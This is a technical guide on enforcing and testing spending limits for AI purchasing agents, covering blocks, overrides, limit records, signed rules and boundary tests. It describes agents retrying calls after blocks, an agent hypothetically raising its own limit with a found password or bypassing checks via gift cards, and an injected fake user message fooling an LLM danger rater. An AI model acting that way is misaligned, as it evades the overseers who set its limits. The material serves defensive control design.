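A check that fails without anyone noticing is especially dangerous. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software fault also disabled a check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began generating about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and it generated 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. The firm's monitoring teams received no notification because the disabled check would have sent it. To guard against this, a check can send a regular signal that it is running, and the system can refuse actions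 when the signal stops.

### How AI agents react to a refusal

When the payment service declines an order, the agent might choose a cheaper chair, give up, or submit the same order again. Elkoussy and Perez measured how often agents repeat a blocked call unchanged. They gave seven models tasks with strict procedures, such as calling one tool for even numbers and another for odd ones. The tools only did arithmetic, so a program could determine the correct sequence of calls in advance.

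In one arrangement, if an agent's call broke the procedure, a program blocked it and warned the agent. If the agent's next call was identical, the program treated it as a deliberate override and let it run. This is a soft block in this report's sense, although Elkoussy and Perez reserve the term for a stricter arrangement.

| Rule broken | Times the program intervened | Repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|
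| Which tool to use | 1,213 | 0.16% |
| Inputs given in the task | 61,111 | 4.08% |
| Order of the calls | 62,811 | 1.08% |
| Number of calls | 10,088 | 0.50% |

The agents rarely used the override, repeating a blocked call in about 2.4 percent of cases. This low rate doesn't show that they followed the rules, because the program counted an agent as having accepted a warning whenever its next call was different, even if that call also broke a rule. For example, a purchasing agent that was refused at $520 and then tried $510, still over its limit, would count as having accepted the warning. The program intervened about 54 times per run on average, so the agents kept attempting calls that broke the rules. One model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, caused about 96,000 of the 135,000 interventions, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model's behavior.

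The stricter arrangement ended the run once an agent had broken the same rule three times. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Arrangement | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 76% | 65% |
| Block, but allow an identical repeat | 85% | 67% |
| Block, and end the run after three violations of one rule | 75% | 52% |

The compliance score weights some rules more than others and counts required steps that never happened. This explains how the strictest arrangement could score slightly lower than no enforcement, since an agent whose run ends early can't complete the rest of the procedure.

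The averages also combine opposite effects on different models. With blocks and warnings, Gemma-4-31B's share of correct answers rose from 51 to 91 percent, but five of the seven models gave fewer correct answers than before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94 to 71 percent. It had often reached the right answer without following the procedure, and the warnings apparently disrupted this approach.

None of the rules was a spending cap, and the tools had no real consequences, so the rates may not carry over to purchases. Still, the results favour letting an agent continue after a refusal if it can do no harm by trying again. The payment service can decline the $400 order and report that $300 is left, so the agent can look for a cheaper chair. It should also limit the number of attempts, for example by alerting the finance manager after five refusals in a row. It shouldn't become more lenient with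 each attempt, as RATION's thresholds do.

### Allow, review or deny

A refusal stops the agent from buying the $520 spare part that would restart the production line. Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that can answer each proposed action with a third verdict, "require review", as well as "allow" or "deny".

A set of mandatory checks, called gates, then has to pass before the action can go ahead. They cover matters such as whether the information is up to date, whether a reviewer is available and whether an earlier failure is still unresolved. Each gate *g* returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or ⊥ if the result is unknown. If δ is the step that the policy has selected next, the system may act only when

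δ = act, and *g* = 1 for every gate that applies

An unknown result blocks the action, just as a failure does. When a gate fails, the system may try again a limited number of times, use a different component, ask a person, wait or stop.

Suppose the company changes its policy so that orders between $500 and $1,000 need review. The spare part would then go through these steps:

1. The verdict on the $520 order is "require review".
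2. The system checks whether a qualified reviewer can answer before the deadline. If not, it waits or stops, and never approves the order by default.
3. The finance manager approves the order. The approval applies to this version of the order and of the policy.
4. Just before payment, the system runs all the gates again. If the shop has raised the price to $560, the approval no longer counts.

The finance manager's approval remains valid if she goes home after giving it, because she only has to be available when the system requests it.

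Zabolotnii tested these features in 18 scenarios that he wrote himself. The full contract gave the expected result in all 18, compared with 13 for a version that accepted approvals after the circumstances had changed and 16 for one that assumed a reviewer was always available. The scenarios show what each feature is for but don't measure how often a company would need it. In a later simulation with 72 attempted actions, a separately written program that followed the same policy did exactly as well as the contract, so the benefit came from the policy rather than a particular design.

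A third verdict also doesn't help when the checks miss the problem. A language model from another company wrote 124 test cases for a coding agent without seeing how the checks worked. The contract should have stopped the agent's change in 79 of these cases, but it let 35 through. Some of those 35 were outside what the checks were meant to detect or resulted from faults in the test. With such cases excluded, the contract missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter.

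Review also needs enough reviewers. If the agents send 30 orders an hour for review and the finance manager can properly examine 20, the queue grows by 10 an hour. She then has to delay orders or approve some unread, and approving them unread does not check the agents' decisions. The company can avoid this by narrowing the range of orders that need review until the expected number fits the time available.

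### Granting an override

An override allows an action that exceeds the limit. Only someone other than the requester can override a hard block, and that person should have the authority to accept the additional risk. For example, the finance manager might approve a single order up to $1,000, but if the day's spending could exceed $2,500, the finance director, who set that figure, must decide.

The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't imitate. Zabolotnii describes a research system in which a language model rated the danger of each action from the text of the conversation, and any action rated 3 out of 10 or higher had to wait for a person. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs. If the finance manager instead approves orders by signing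 in to the payment service, a message in the agent's conversation that claims to be from her has no effect.

An override should cover a specific action. If the finance manager raises the order limit to $520 for the day, the agent can buy the spare part, but it can also place two more $520 orders for something else. If she approves one order from one merchant for $520, the agent can buy only that part.

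An exception to a limit should also expire. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, Citigroup relaxed a control that suspends orders after a large price movement, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 percent. It didn't review the change until after the incident in May 2022. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only 8 orders, and it might have suspended more at the old threshold. If the change had expired after three months, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it. The approval for the spare part could expire after one use or at the end of the day, whichever comes first.

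People can also get around a limit by changing it. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. They didn't know these changes needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but it wasn't a hard limit for the traders because they could change it without approval.

If people often override a limit, the company can examine a sample of the orders they let through to find out whether the limit is wrong or the block is too weak. If nearly all of the orders were necessary, the limit is too low or measures the wrong quantity. If many were mistakes, people are approving orders without checking them, and the company should use a hard block or require a second person's approval. The company needs a log of overrides to do this review. Citigroup's internal auditors found in August 2020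 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in Europe were appropriate.

Leaving such a limit unchanged also does harm, because people learn to dismiss its warnings. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders. The trader explained that traders often received this warning because of problems with market data and price limits. This time, a software update had wrongly applied price limits to the orders, and those limits delayed the trade and caused a small loss.

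The purchasing company might find that it grants an override on the last working day of almost every month. The finance director could set a higher limit for those days in advance and accept the larger possible loss. If that loss would be too large, the agent can spread the orders over two days.

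## Recording who set the limit and where it is enforced

If the finance director raises the limit for the last working day of the month, the payment service applies the new value, but its settings page shows only a number. A colleague who finds $3,000 there a year later can't tell whether the director approved it, an engineer mistyped it or somebody forgot to change it back. The company therefore needs to keep a limit record outside the payment service.

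### The fields of a limit record

This is a complete record for the daily limit, as it might look in June 2026.

| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which limit is this? | PURCHASING-DAILY |
| Plain statement | What does it mean? | The purchasing agent may spend at most $2,000 in any 24 hours |
| Exact predicate | What does the program test? | *a* and *S* are present, *a* > 0 and *S* + *a* ≤ 200,000, where *a* is the new order and *S* the total committed in the past 24 hours |
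| Value and unit | How much of what? | 200,000 US cents, with tax and shipping |
| Scope | Which actions count? | Every order by any copy of the agent, on any card or account it can use |
| Set by | Who chose the value, and by what authority? | Finance director, under the board's spending policy |
| Approved by | Who else agreed? | Chief executive, 2 March 2026 |
| Reason and evidence | Why this value? | The company can tolerate losing $2,500 a day; the other $500 covers an order missing from the total. Evidence: trial against last year's orders |
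| Enforcement point | What stops a breach? | Payment service, before it approves a charge; software 5.2, rules file 3 |
| Implemented by | Who set up the check? | Payments engineer |
| Answerable for its working | Who must act if it fails? | Finance manager |
| Data source | Where does the total come from? | The payment service's list of approved orders and later charges |
| Action at the limit | What happens to the order? | The service declines it and reports the amount left; it also declines if the total is missing |
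| Override | Who may allow an exception? | Finance manager, for one order up to $1,000; finance director if the total could exceed $2,500 |
| Last test | When did someone last see it work? | 1 June 2026: with $1,700 spent, the service declined $300.01 |
| Review date | When must someone reconsider it? | 1 March 2027 |
| History | What has changed, and why? | 2 March 2026: set at $2,000; no changes since |

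The $500 order limit needs its own record, because it has a different predicate and somebody may change it separately.

The plain statement and the predicate are both necessary because employees and auditors read the statement, while the payment service applies the predicate. If the statement were "at most $2,000 a day", an employee could reasonably expect the budget to reset at midnight, which it doesn't.

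The reason for a limit is the hardest entry to reconstruct later. An engineer who joins the company in 2028 can look up the value in the payment service and test where it declines orders. The engineer would not learn from either that the director was prepared to lose $2,500, and without that figure nobody can work out whether $2,200 would also be acceptable.

### Three people to name

The finance director chooses the value, the payments engineer turns it into a rule that the service applies, and the finance manager answers for its working. She arranges the tests, looks at the refusals and acts when the check fails. If the record names only one of them, people take every problem to that person:

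- **Only the finance director.** One morning the service declines every order. Employees call the director, who can't tell a faulty total from a spent budget.
- **Only the engineer.** An employee complains about a declined order, and the engineer, who appears to own the limit, raises it without telling the director.
- **Only the finance manager.** She can demonstrate that the service declines orders above $2,000, but can't explain why the limit is $2,000 or whether it should change when the company doubles in size.

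Under Koch's procurement rule, the evidence for a purchase above 5,000 euros is an approval token with the requester's identity and the time, kept in a log that nobody can alter. But his notation allows only one owner, so an auditor could find out who approved a particular purchase but not who set the 5,000-euro limit.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), a proposed format for the rules that govern an AI agent, divides the work more clearly. Compliance specialists write the rules, and engineers make sure the system conforms to them without having to interpret the law. The format requires an owner for the whole card and has a separate field for the owner of its periodic review.

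In a small company, one person may do two of these jobs, and the record should then name that person twice. But if the director also types the value into the payment service, nobody else may notice an extra zero. The chief executive would catch it when approving the limit only if she checked the setting itself, not just the proposal.

### Limits that nothing enforces

The enforcement-point field must accept "nowhere" as an entry. If the form requires a component, an employee recording a limit that nothing enforces has to either omit the limit or name something that doesn't enforce it, such as the agent's instructions. At Knight Capital, an accurate entry for the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have been "nowhere", because PMON displayed positions but couldn't stop orders. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, and according to the SEC, staff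 had to correct it before they could evaluate the controls.

With "nowhere" as a permitted entry, a company can count its stated limits. Suppose it has 40 limits across all its agents:

| Enforced at | Limits |
|---|---|
| A named component, tested within six months | 14 |
| A named component, not tested within six months | 7 |
| Nowhere, but a program sends an alert | 8 |
| Nowhere | 11 |

The company has recent evidence that 14 of its agents' 40 limits work. A board told only the total would probably assume that all 40 do. The company can rank the other 26 by the loss each could allow and start with the largest.

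A limit that isn't enforced anywhere has to be recorded as "nowhere" rather than left blank, because a blank may only mean that nobody has checked. A separate "unknown" entry is useful for limits inherited from a supplier or a former colleague.

Managers may be reluctant to record that a limit isn't enforced, since a regulator or claimant could use the entry against the company. That risk tempts people to write something vaguer, but an auditor who trusts a false entry will rely on protection that doesn't exist. A limit recorded as enforced "nowhere" could also stay that way permanently. This is less likely if the entry has a review date and names the person who accepted the gap.

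### A raised value without an explanation

Suppose the history of the daily limit looks like this in October:

| Date | Change | Made by | Approved by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Set at $2,000 | Payments engineer | Chief executive | Tolerable loss of $2,500, less $500 for an order missing from the total |
| 14 August 2026 | Raised to $5,000 | admin | (blank) | As requested |

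Because one $500 order is missing from the total, the agent could now spend $5,500 in 24 hours, more than twice what the director was prepared to lose. Someone may have raised the limit for an office move and not lowered it afterwards. An engineer may have copied the value from another agent's settings. Someone tired of declined orders may have raised it, or the agent itself may have found the password and done so. These explanations call for very different responses, but several people share the "admin" account, so the account name doesn't show who made the change.

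The charges can help the finance manager decide whether to restore the old value. If spending exceeded $2,000 on only three days, all in the week after the change, the need was probably temporary. If it has exceeded $2,000 every week since, restoring the old value would block orders that the office may need. If the charges are inconclusive, the company should return to the last value with a complete entry, because a wrongly declined order usually costs less than an unlimited mistake, and anyone who needs the higher value can apply for it.

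A good entry gives a reason that a later reader can check. For example, the director might raise the limit to $2,500 because six months of comparisons with the bank statements found no order missing from the total, so the company no longer needed the $500 margin. A reviewer could repeat the comparison. If the company later switched to a payment service that counted orders more slowly, the reviewer could also see from the entry that the limit had to come down again.

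Software can refuse a change that has no reason or approver, but it would accept "as requested". Somebody has to read the reasons.

### How existing records compare

Several industries already keep such records, each covering part of the list. The table compares US reactor specifications, the alarm databases of process plants such as refineries, Policy Cards, and the signed mandates that authorise an agent to make payments for a user under AP2.

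| Field | Reactor specifications and their bases | Master alarm database | Policy Card | AP2 Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | Yes | Yes | Inside a free-text condition | Yes |
| Who set or approved it | The operator proposes it and the NRC approves it | Usually in separate change records | Owner and approvals | The signer |
| Reason | Yes | The consequence of not responding | For exceptions, with links to policies for the rest | No |
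| Enforcement point | Yes, for automatic shutdowns | None, because a person responds | No field in the printed schema | The protocol assigns it |
| Action at the limit | Yes | The operator's response | Allow, deny or escalate | Reject the payment |
| Last test | Required intervals, with results kept elsewhere | Kept elsewhere | No field in the printed schema | No |
| Review or expiry date | No | Depends on the plant | Yes | Optional expiry time |
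| In use | At US power reactors | At many process plants | Proposed in 2025 | Pre-release version |

The written reasons for a reactor's specifications are called bases. For the example safety limit of 2,735 psi on coolant pressure, the basis is an engineering code that allows vessel pressure to briefly reach 110 percent of its design value. Federal regulations exclude the applicant's summary of the bases from the specifications, so only the limit binds the plant. The plant can therefore correct a basis without amending its licence, but it needs a procedure to keep the bases consistent with the specifications.

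**Alarm databases.** ISA-18.2, a standard for alarms in process plants, calls for a master alarm database of all approved alarms and their settings. For each alarm, engineers record the value at which it sounds, its priority, what is likely to happen if nobody responds and what the operator should do. A signal that requires no response shouldn't be an alarm. These are monitored limits, and the database records what a person has to do and how quickly, which other records tend to omit. The purchasing company could apply the same test to its alerts. An e-mail at $1,500 is of little use if nobody has decided what the finance manager should do when she receives it.

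Mavračić's Policy Cards format is the closest to the record above. A card is a structured file with an owner, a version number, dates of validity, rules, logging requirements and a procedure for changes. Each rule has an identifier, actor, action, resource, condition and effect. A validator program rejects cards with missing sections or inconsistent dates.

In one example, a payments agent at a British bank may make a payment on its own if the amount is at most 2,000, the customer's identity check has passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee isn't new and a few similar conditions hold. The amount has no currency, presumably because the bank's transfer system works in pounds. The validator wouldn't flag this, since it treats the condition as plain text. The three printed rules also don't cover a 5,000 payment to a known payee with a low risk score and no other warning signs. That payment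 is too large for the rule that allows payments, but it doesn't trigger the rule that requires a person's approval or the one that denies payments. The result depends on another rule or on the default of the program that applies the card.

The example also sets no limit on the daily total. A detector flags more than three payments within an hour, so an agent that made three payments of 2,000 every hour could move 144,000 in a day without triggering it.

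The biggest gap is that the card need not record where a limit is enforced. Mavračić describes gateways that apply the rules, but also agents that read their own card and decide whether an action is permitted. Only the gateway enforces the limit, yet the card could be identical in both cases. The banking example sets a target that at most 1 percent of payment attempts violate the policy. If a gateway applied the rule to every payment, a sensible target would be zero.

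Exceptions need a more thorough record, with an approver, a justification and a period of validity. In a medical example, a remote clinic may depart from a rule for 12 hours with two people's approval. The validator can guarantee that an exception ends, but the required pattern for the period would accept even 999 years. The paper has worked examples from banking, medicine and defence but reports no organisation that uses the cards, and it leaves institutional adoption to future work.

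**Payment mandates.** AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a written procedure for evaluating each type of limit, so a mandate has an exact predicate. If a purchase falls outside the limits, the merchant or the payment credential provider can bring the user back to approve it in person, which works like an override for a single order.

However, the company couldn't write its daily limit directly, because AP2's budget has a maximum and a currency but no time window. A $2,000 budget would last as long as the mandate. A separate setting controls how often the agent may pay, but it doesn't reset the budget. The finance director could sign a new $2,000 mandate every morning that expires after 24 hours, but that would have the same weakness as a budget that resets at midnight. AP2 allows new types of limit, so somebody could define a rolling budget.

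A mandate records a permission. It doesn't include the reason for a limit, the date the limit was last tested or the history of its values, so a company that used mandates would still need its own record of these.

AP2 isn't yet a settled standard. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added payments without a person present, still has a pre-release number. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), AP2 will be reviewed and developed further by a working group of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa lead the group, which also received Verifiable Intent, a format from Mastercard and Google for a shared record of what a user has approved.

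PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in ordinary card payments, merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, has proposed a service where they could register and look up these authorisations.

### Tying a record to the running system

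A record is useful only if the payment service is running the rules that it describes. The company can establish this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineer puts the rules file into a standard form. Two files can contain the same rules in a different order and would otherwise have different hashes. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works together with AP2, requires such a form for the data that its parties sign.
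2. A program calculates the hash of the file.
3. The finance director signs the hash, the limit's identifier and the version number with a private key that only she controls. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.
4. The engineer loads the file, and the payment service calculates the hash of the rules it is actually running.
5. The finance manager, or a program, compares the two hashes.

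If *r* is the approved file, *r′* the running one and *H* the hash function, then *H*(*r′*) = *H*(*r*) shows that the files are identical. The signature shows that somebody with the director's key approved *r*. Signatures on old files remain valid, so without the version number an engineer could load last December's file, which has a $3,000 limit, and it would pass the signature check. Mavračić similarly has the company store each card's version and hash in a registry before the agent goes into service, and every change creates a new version that needs approval.

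AP2 links several documents in this way. The user signs an open mandate containing the limits and the agent's public key. Once the agent has found a purchase, the merchant signs the final order. The agent then signs a closed mandate containing the hash of the open mandate. The payment part of the closed mandate also contains the hash of the merchant's order, so the hashes no longer match if the merchant later changes the price. Finally, the payment processor signs a receipt containing the hash of the closed mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can trace a payment back to the limits the user signed.

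The investigator needs the original documents for this, because a hash can verify a file but can't be used to recreate it. AP2 notes that the parties have to store the mandates exactly as they were sent. The specification does not cover how long they must keep them. If the merchant and the agent's provider both delete an order after 90 days, the investigator can still prove that a payment took place but may be unable to find out what it was for.

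### What a valid signature leaves open

These checks don't show that the limit is sensible. If the director signs a limit of $20,000 by mistake, the signature is valid, the hashes match and the payment service enforces the wrong limit. A signature also can't prove that the signer read the document. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring that the user see the terms before signing, on a screen run by ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, and the merchant has to trust the provider that the user agreed. AP2 forbids giving the agent access to the provider's key, because the agent could then write its own permissions.

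Matching hashes also don't rule out changes outside the rules file. An update to the payment service could make it treat a missing total as zero, so the record includes the software version as well as the rules file. Because the service calculates its own hash, a company that can't inspect its provider's systems has to trust that the provider calculated the hash from the running rules and didn't just return the expected one.

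Koch notes that proving a safety check ran is not the same as proving safety, and this holds even when every check in the log ran correctly. In AP2, for example, two closed mandates can both carry valid signatures even though the agent used the same open mandate twice. AP2 suggests that ordinary code inspect each mandate before signing it with the agent's key, so that the language model can't sign a second one by itself. Payment networks may also reject the duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

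A purchase that never reaches the check is harder to detect. If the agent pays with a gift card stored at a shop, the payment service's records remain complete and correctly signed, because they contain only the orders the service received. To find the purchase, the finance manager has to compare deliveries and the statements for every account with those records and look for a payment that has no matching entry.

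## Testing that the limit is enforced

The record for the daily limit lists one test, in which the payment service declined an order for $300.01 after the agent had spent $1,700. The test shows that the service can decline an order, but it doesn't cover parallel orders, other ways of paying or what happens if the check fails. The next software update could also make the result outdated.

Enforcement of a limit is unproven until the limit has been triggered, either in operation or in a test. *Bounded Loops* reports that a time limit in its own agent system went untested. All 69 tasks in the system's catalogue had a declared maximum running time. The software validated this number, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the elapsed time only between attempts. A single attempt at one task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds before an unrelated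 default stopped it.

The existing tests hadn't revealed the missing enforcement because they used a demonstration program that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds. The missing enforcement had also hidden badly chosen limits. In 65 of the tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds for a single attempt. A working limit would have stopped most runs during the first or second attempt. The paper recommends asking, for every limit, which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement.

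### The test sequence

The tests should send scripted orders to the payment service instead of asking the agent to overspend. The agent might decline on its own, as the models in Ling and colleagues' study did when a user requested a trade above the cap, and the order would never reach the check. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise scripts a model's decisions to test the enforcement rather than how often a model proposes something forbidden.

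Each forbidden order also needs a permitted counterpart, because a service that declined everything would pass any test made up only of forbidden ones. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may raise a card's daily cash limit only after the customer has supplied two of four identifying details. One test supplies two details and another only one. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) tests every boundary of its trading agents in both directions. All 250 cases passed, although these were the developers' own tests.

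For the purchasing agent, each group of tests below starts with nothing spent unless the table gives a total.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One order for $499.99 | Approve | A wrong unit, or another rule that blocks the order |
| One order for $500.00 | Approve | The check uses "less than" instead of "at most" |
| One order for $500.01 | Decline | No enforcement, or rounding to whole dollars |
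| Four orders for $450, then one for $200.01 | Approve four, decline the last | The service keeps no total or updates it late |
| Then $200.00, then $0.01 | Approve, then decline | The service counted the declined order, or hasn't yet counted the approved one |
| $1,500 spent, 20 orders for $500 at once | Approve one, or at most two | More orders can be missing from the total than the margin allows for |
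| $2,000 spent, $20 by every other route | Decline, or no way to pay | The limit covers only part of the agent's spending |
| Check switched off, order for $20 | Decline, and a separate program raises an alert | The check fails open, or nobody learns of the outage |
| Check answers after a long delay | No payment before the answer, and a late approval has no effect | The service pays by default or pays twice |
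| Total frozen at $1,700 while the agent spends $300 more, then an order for $300 | Decline | The service relies on old data |

Testers should run the series of orders that crosses $2,000 twice, once with pauses between the orders and once as fast as possible. If spending exceeds the limit only in the fast run, the running total is lagging behind the orders.

In the parallel test, two approvals would bring spending to $2,500, which is the most the finance director will tolerate. A race doesn't show up every time, so the test needs many runs. *Token Budgets* (2026), which compares ways of sharing a budget among three agents running at once, repeats each arrangement 30 times. If a race let extra orders through in one run out of 20, there would still be a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) of not seeing it in 30 runs. Engineers can make the fault easier to find by adding a short delay between reading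 the total and updating it, so more orders overlap.

The test of other routes has to cover every way the agent can pay. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's order-entry system had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a share's average daily trading volume, but the block applied only to orders sent directly to an exchange. A test of that route would have passed, but the mistaken $444 billion order was sent through the trading algorithm, where the block did not apply.

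The test with a frozen total exposes a gap in the company's predicate, which requires the total to be present but sets no maximum age for it. The service would therefore approve the $300 order. The company needs to add a maximum age short enough that the total omits at most one order.

Negative totals leave a similar gap. Citigroup's software used −1 when a price was unavailable. If the payment service also used −1 for a missing total, *S* would count as present and every order up to $500 would pass. Requiring *S* ≥ 0 would prevent this.

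If an action can last a long time, one test should use a single long action. The budget check in *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents that design circuits, runs only between calls. A check like this could pass every test that uses short calls and still let one long call exceed the budget.

Engineers can check whether the tests are good enough by planting faults in a copy of the system. They might change "at most" to "less than", raise the limit to $20,000 or delete the check. At least one test should fail for each fault. When Lin and colleagues planted eight faults in each of two customer-service agents, their tests detected all eight in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent.

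The planted faults also need to change from time to time. *Bounded Loops* reports that its repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but accepted 23.3 percent of those damaged in a new way.

### Testing the whole path

Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time. The regulator found this insufficient because the tests didn't follow an order from one system to the next. Tests across systems could have revealed missing controls and inconsistent data, and shown what happens to a mistaken order on its way to the market.

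A refusal can even cause a loss when the people or systems around the limit can't handle it. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company to Citigroup from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The exchange's limit worked correctly and rejected both orders because each exceeded €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase moved the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price reversed the next morning.

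At the purchasing company, two components could each pass their own tests and still leave some orders unchecked. Suppose the gateway's engineers remove the $500 check because the payment service also has one, but the payment service applies it only to card payments. Neither component would then check an order paid for with a gift card.

A path test should begin with an order as the agent would send it and end at the merchant, where the tester confirms that no charge arrived instead of relying on a "declined" entry in the payment service's log. *Bounded Loops* reports three checks that took their answer from the thing they were supposed to examine. One of them, a test of a platform's installation policy, consulted a stand-in written to agree with it.

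### Language models as judges of test results

A program can check whether a test run stayed within a spending limit by adding up the charges. For less exact rules, companies often have a language model read the transcript and decide whether the run complied. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how reliable these verdicts are.

Agents running on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it handled 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. Some customers asked for things that company policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. Im scored every conversation in four ways:

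- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- A language model judged the transcript.
- The same model judged the transcript with the company's policy in its prompt.
- A simple program compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one.

The language model gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2 percent of conversations. Its consistency therefore did not show that its verdicts were accurate.

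Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing these verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. Im also had stronger models judge these conversations from the full transcripts.

| Judge | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Correct conversations it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
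| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

Given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also failed most of the correct conversations, so it would have been of little use. The simple program also caught every forbidden change and failed only two correct conversations, but someone must specify in advance which requests call for a change. The program also missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

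The study covers two kinds of customer service, and its judges all come from one developer. Im and a colleague did the labelling, so the labels are less independent than outsiders' labels would be.

### What a run without breaches proves

If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

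(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a breach | 95% upper bound | Breaches this still allows in 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls this kind of calculation well established and says it is typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. If one of the 300 trials had breached the limit, the bound would be about 1.6 percent. The company would then have to repair the fault and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

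As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95 percent confidence in the bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5 percent. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The calculation is useful for things that vary between trials, such as the timing of parallel orders or an agent's behaviour. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so repeating the same $500.01 order 300 times doesn't amount to 300 trials. Even when results can vary, similar trials provide less evidence than different ones. If the 300 trials consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, they may provide no more evidence than 30 trials, and the bound could be as high as 9.5 percent.

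The trials also have to resemble real use. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each test case must be as likely in testing as in real operation. Suppose the check fails only when two orders overlap, and orders overlap in one of every 1,000 trials. A run of 300 trials would have a 74 percent chance of containing no overlap, and in that case the company would report a bound of 1 percent. If one order in ten overlaps with another at the end of the month, the breach rate on those days could reach 10 percent.

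The bound no longer applies once the system changes. A new model might place orders in a pattern the tests didn't include. An agent that tries another route after each refusal, or an attacker looking for a gap, will also reach rare cases far more often than random trials do.

A team that keeps testing until it likes the result can't use the formula either, because the formula assumes that the team chose the number of trials beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bound on the probability of encountering a failure that the tests haven't yet produced, which remains valid no matter when testing stops. In its simplest form, this method also assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the same distribution.

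### Formal analysis of the rules

Tests cover only the orders that someone submits. Counted in cents, there are about 10 billion combinations of an order *a* up to $500 and an earlier total *S* up to $2,000. A solver can check all possible values of *a* and *S* for a case where the rules approve the order although *a* > 50,000 or *S* + *a* > 200,000. If the solver proves that no such case exists, no approved order exceeds either limit.

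This method is more useful for a rule set that has grown over the years than for four short conditions, where the answer is obvious. If someone added a rule that approves any order up to $1,000 from an emergency supplier, the solver would find a counterexample, such as an order for $500.01 from that supplier. The company should also use the solver to check that the rules approve at least some orders, because rules that decline everything never exceed a limit.

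de Niza and colleagues wrote their drone's enforcer as logical formulas for the same reason, so that a solver can analyse it exhaustively.

For the purchasing agent, a proof about the rules leaves three questions open:

- **Are the inputs correct?** The proof concerns the number *S*, not the money spent. If the total omits a $400 order, the rules can approve orders that bring true spending to $2,400.
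- **Does every payment reach the rules?** A purchase with a gift card may never be subject to them.
- **Does the running system match the analysed one?** *Bounded Loops* contains a correct theorem about a tamper-evident log, but the released software didn't write the log in the form that the theorem assumed. Nobody noticed for four releases.

The company benefits from both running boundary tests on the live system and proving that the rules enforce the limit. The tests can reveal where the live system differs from the analysed rules, and the proof covers the amounts that nobody tested.

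### Continuing checks

To detect drift, a program can compare the limits on record with those in the running system every night. It should find recorded limits that are missing from the running system, as well as running limits that have no record.

Citigroup's recorded limits differed from the ones running in its systems in several ways. Its 2021 review of thresholds was supposed to confirm that the two matched, but it missed a wrong entry for the maximum size of an open order. An outside review found the error in 2022, along with controls on price and trading volume that had no entry. In an earlier case, engineers still hadn't made a requested limit change after six months. Since either the record or the system can be wrong, a person should decide which one to correct.

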